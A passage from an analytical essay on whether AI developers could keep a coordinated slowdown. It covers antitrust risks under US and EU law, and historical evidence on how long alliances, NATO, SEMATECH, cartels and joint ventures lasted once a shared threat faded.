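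*IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a bargain in which a technology leader shares some of its advances with a laggard, and in return the laggard stays away from the most dangerous work. The bargain can last even if the partners can't verify each other's behavior, but sometimes only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. These partners resemble the harvester ants of Pine Valley more than the fire ants, since each has a reason to keep the other as long as the contributions continue.

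### The antitrust problem

Developers who agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could fall into this category. The firm thinks a court would treat companies much more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their timetables separately.

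Felstead compares the legal risks of several designs for a pause. A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has agreed to nothing. If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still works much like a joint restriction. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. Notification, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that the developers made an agreement.

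A safety motive may not protect allied developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but that a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal authorities decide. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, the states oppose exceptions for particular industries.

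Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for that agreement. Developers who agree on a minimum level of safety would therefore need to leave each other free to exceed it. The same article quotes David Lawrence, a former US Justice Department official, who is more favourable to pacing and argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

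Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, objects to companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time because he fears the combination would protect them from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

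These reassurances don't clearly extend to pacing. The federal authorities said in 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq points out that this doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, but he was speaking of talks that appeared to be more about safety cooperation than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption broad enough for a coordinated slowdown.

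Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower bill that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would protect a form of cooperation that demands little of developers and that they already practise to some extent, but would leave more demanding forms in doubt.

Congress could remove the doubt by ordering developers to stop or slow down when their models reach certain capabilities. Felstead regards this as the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he saw no sign in June that such a law was close. Congress could also fine developers for leaving. In the repeated game with the larger prize, a developer gains 6 in the first round by leaving, so a fine of 6 would keep it in the alliance at any δ. If the authorities caught only one violation in four, the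 fine would have to be 24.

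## Have human alliances ended when the shared threat passed?

States and companies resemble AI developers more closely than ants do, because they can foresee the end of an alliance, sign contracts, and leave with most of what they own. Some of their alliances broke up within months of the shared threat passing, and others lasted for decades.

### The victors of 1945

From 1941 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together. *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (Walt, 1997) calls this a purely expedient alliance because its members had very different governments and political values. The allies coordinated their campaigns, and the United States sent its partners weapons, vehicles and food. It was less open with its most valuable technology. British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb, but the two governments hid the project from the Soviet Union, which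 learned about it from spies.

The Soviet-American partnership lasted only a few months after the victory. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* explains that once partners no longer fear a common enemy, they begin to worry about how the others will use their power. Walt adds that a grave threat can override opposed ideologies, but only while the threat lasts.

Yet the United States and Britain stayed close after the war. In 1946 Congress stopped most sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, but three years later both countries helped found NATO. They had similar political systems, and both now feared the Soviet Union. Germany's defeat therefore can't fully explain why the wartime alliance split where it did; whom each partner feared next also mattered.

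The Balkan League ended more the way an alliance of founding queens does. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece fought Turkey together from 1912, and within weeks of their victory in May 1913 they were at war with each other. Walt argues that offensive alliances are more fragile than defensive ones, because victory removes their purpose and leaves spoils to quarrel over. The conquered land was a prize that one partner could seize from another, as Premise 4 of the argument by analogy requires.

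Walt also argues that an alliance can weaken while the danger remains, because a member that has become stronger, or has better weapons, may be able to protect itself and need its allies less. This is Premise 3 applied to states. But Walt thinks some experts clearly exaggerated during the Cold War when they expected nuclear weapons to make alliances between great powers obsolete. France, which had its own nuclear weapons, pulled out of NATO's joint military command in the 1960s but remained a member of the alliance. Walt thinks France could safely leave the command because the American commitment to the rest of Europe protected it anyway.

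### NATO without the Soviet Union

The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in 1949, mainly to defend themselves against the Soviet Union. Under Article 5 of their treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Over the next 40 years they built a joint military command, planned and trained together, and agreed on common standards for equipment.

Realist scholars think that states ally mainly to balance against a powerful threat. In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the leading realist Kenneth Waltz predicted that NATO had years left, but not many.

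Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, argued that NATO's survival depended on the assets it had built. Some of an alliance's assets are specific to one threat, such as plans to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Others are general, such as procedures for reaching decisions and running a military operation. An alliance with enough general assets can turn to new problems with few added resources. Wallander found the usual explanation, that maintaining an existing institution takes fewer resources than building a new one, incomplete because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's own alliance, had also existed for decades and had disappeared.

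Her model predicted that NATO would shed the assets it had built for the Soviet threat and reuse the rest. To test it, she interviewed officials who had worked on NATO policy in the 1990s. They said the war in Bosnia had shown how useful the joint command still was, since neither the United Nations nor Europe's other security organisations had anything like it. One official thought the allies could not have acted in Bosnia at all without common standards, because "the nozzles would not fit". The officials also described a "silence procedure", in which the secretary-general circulates a proposal that takes effect unless a member objects. When NATO began to train with countries outside the alliance, it taught them its existing methods.

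Some of NATO's equipment did not suit the new work. The alliance had prepared to hold ground against a large army, whereas peacekeeping needed lighter, more mobile forces. This supports Wallander's distinction, but her sources had a stake in NATO's survival. Walt points out that NATO supports a network of officials, officers and analysts who have spent their careers on it and would resist closing it even if it were no longer useful.

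Waltz defended his position in 2000, arguing that NATO had survived because the United States found it useful for influencing European policy, so its survival showed the power of a strong state rather than the strength of an institution. Wallander accepts that American power mattered but replies that it can't explain the wider pattern, because the European Union also adapted well in the 1990s without depending on American support. The two explanations are compatible for NATO, since a strong member has more reason to preserve an alliance that can still be useful.

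A third explanation is that the members had come to see themselves as a community. According to Brookings' *NATO's Purpose After the Cold War* (2001), they had ruled out using force to settle disputes with one another, with the possible exception of Greece and Turkey. Walt doubts that such bonds would survive a serious conflict of interest, because politicians owe their careers to their own voters.

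The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that NATO might soon have no major operation to run, for the first time in 20 years. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. By 2024 NATO had 32 members, twice as many as in 1991. Waltz's forecast was wrong about the timing, because NATO lasted more than two decades without its original enemy. No one can know whether it would have lasted much longer, because a threat from Moscow has returned.

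### Rival chip makers

SEMATECH is a closer match for AI developers because its members were direct competitors. In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in the world market for computer chips. Fourteen leading American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up SEMATECH in 1987 to do research together. The federal government gave it $100 million a year (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*), and the members contributed about as much, along with some of their engineers.

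SEMATECH's members shared research on how to make chips, but not their designs, and they were reluctant to reveal their best production methods. SEMATECH therefore shifted towards helping the American companies that supplied them all with equipment. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) offer a reason for both the sharing and the reluctance. They estimated that most of what a chip maker learns from production stays inside the company, but a significant fraction spills over to others. Each member therefore had secrets worth keeping, and all could save money by not repeating the same research.

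Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, had left by early 1993. LSI Logic and Micron objected to the shift towards equipment suppliers. No rival seized anything when they left, and they carried on making chips.

By then the threat was fading. American companies regained the largest share of the world market in 1993, helped by a trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition against Japanese memory chips, and growing demand for American processors. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) noted that federal support was due to expire at the end of 1992 and argued against extending it. The government did extend it, but SEMATECH's board later decided to do without federal money after 1996, and the members kept paying. By the end of the decade they were also working with foreign chip makers, although SEMATECH had begun as a defence against foreign competition. It later moved from Texas to New York State,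 where a public university absorbed what remained of it in 2015.

SEMATECH therefore outlived the Japanese threat by about 20 years, but with different members and a different purpose. Irwin and Klenow's research helps to explain why the members kept paying. They found that members spent about 9 per cent less on research in total than they otherwise would have. This fits the view that SEMATECH mainly spared members from duplicating each other's work. If it had committed them to research that also benefited other companies, their spending should have risen. Companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to continue even without a subsidy or a shared threat.

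*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes this effect as small and only marginally significant. The companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways. Opinions also differed on SEMATECH's wider success. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasts Irwin and Klenow's findings with a favourable 1992 government report, which concluded that such a consortium can improve an industry's technological position.

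### Evidence from 304 alliances

These cases are a biased sample. Historians remember the wartime alliance because its collapse led to the Cold War, and political scientists study NATO because its survival surprised them, but few people write about alliances that quietly expired.

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 military alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989 and recorded how each one ended.

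| How the alliance ended | Number | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It ended on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still in force in 2001, or renewed on the same main terms | 44 | Not calculated |

Alliances that ended on schedule were the shortest on average. They often ended because they had served their purpose, so a short alliance did not necessarily fail.

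Leeds and Savun then asked which changes made alliances more likely to end early, either because a member broke the alliance or because both agreed to replace it. They measured the threat to a state by adding up the power of its neighbours and the major powers, leaving out its allies and countries with a similar foreign policy. If the threat to either member had fallen by more than 30 per cent since the alliance began, the risk of an early end at any given time was 62 per cent higher. An alliance with a 5 per cent chance of ending early in a given year would then have about an 8 per cent chance, so most such alliances would still survive the year.

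Other changes mattered at least as clearly. The risk was 88 per cent higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent, and 53 per cent higher after a change in a member's political institutions. The risk more than tripled when a member formed a new alliance with another state, although Leeds and Savun warn that some states seek a new ally because they already want to leave the old one.

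The result for threat is the least secure of these. It is statistically significant at only one of the cut-offs they tried, 30 per cent, and it disappears when the analysis covers only broken alliances. A change in a member's power, by contrast, made a breach about two and a half times as likely. The abstract of the published version, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances*, lists changes in power or political institutions and new alliances as reasons states break their agreements, but does not mention a reduced threat.

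This counts against the view that alliances last only as long as the common enemy does. It fits Premise 3 somewhat better, because a state that has grown stronger may no longer need its partner. But Leeds and Savun did not separate members that grew stronger from those that grew weaker, and a partner may also abandon an ally that has become too weak to help.

The study also linked the terms of an alliance to how it ended. States were 62 per cent less likely to break an alliance that also covered matters such as trade. Fixed-term alliances were much more likely to end in a new agreement, perhaps because the expiry date gave members an occasion to negotiate. But states may simply have signed broader agreements with partners they already trusted, which the study can't rule out.

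States were twice as likely to break alliances that required extensive peacetime military coordination as alliances that required none, which goes against the institutional explanation of NATO. Bennett (1997), in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816–1984*, likewise found no sign among 207 alliances that institutions built up over time made them last, and older alliances were more likely to dissolve. This objection applies only partly to Wallander's argument, because that argument is about the kind of institution an alliance has, not the amount. Leeds and Savun also left out alliances with more than two members, so their sample includes neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact.

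### Cartels and joint ventures

The threat to cartel members' profits is competition among themselves, not an outside enemy. But a cartel resembles a joint slowdown in that each member agrees to hold back and could gain by secretly doing more.

Many cartels last for years even though their members are tempted to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed earlier studies and found an average duration of about five years, though many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems.

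*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) covers 81 international cartels, which lasted about eight years on average. Nearly four in five exchanged sales figures to detect cheating. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales shifted between them were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities.

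In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation keeps a partner in the alliance. The cartel results are consistent with this, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Retaliation may also be a sign that a cartel was already failing. But the results suggest that a partner who retaliates should not expect to restore cooperation.

The authorities had caught all of these cartels, so the sample leaves out any that stayed hidden. The law can also affect how long cartels last. The risk of a cartel ending, from any cause, rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities began to pursue international cartels more vigorously.

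Joint ventures are legal, and companies often set them up with competitors. Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, tested whether a venture is more likely to survive when the partners have other long-term ties, and less likely to when their industry is competitive. He concluded that researchers should pay more attention to the whole economic relationship between two companies and less to the single transaction. Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, found that electronics ventures were more likely to fail when the partners also competed outside them. But a joint venture's end can be a success if one partner has learned what it wanted or buys the other's share.

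### Which alliances lasted?

NATO and SEMATECH both found work that did not depend on their original opponent. Like harvester ant queens that share a nest permanently, their members remained useful to one another after the first emergency. The Soviet Union and the West had joined forces to win the Second World War, and they had little left to do together after winning it.

The cases also differ in how much the partners feared one another. Thies writes in *Why NATO Endures* that members of alliances before 1939 often feared their allies as much as their enemies and expected to become rivals, whereas NATO's members encourage each other to grow stronger. SEMATECH's members were already rivals, but a company that built a better factory posed no military threat to the others. They could also limit their exposure to one another by working on equipment that all of them would buy.

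The lasting alliances could also change their terms. NATO took on peacekeeping, and SEMATECH changed its research, its funding and eventually its membership. The larger samples are consistent with this. Alliances that states renegotiated had lasted longer than those they broke, and cartels with a plan for changing conditions survived better than those without one.

Flexibility may be a result of an alliance's survival as well as a cause, because an alliance that survives for any reason has more time to find a new purpose and revise its terms. Wallander addresses this by looking for features that NATO had before 1991, but she chose NATO knowing that it had survived. A fairer test would be to rate the flexibility of many alliances while their enemies were still strong, then see which ones outlasted the threat.

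A treaty can remain in force after its signatories have stopped cooperating. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a 20-year treaty in 1942, and the Soviet government annulled it only in 1955, long after the two had become opponents. Walt warns that an alliance's meetings and official statements can continue after its members' interests have diverged, and that the members may discover this only when they need each other's help.
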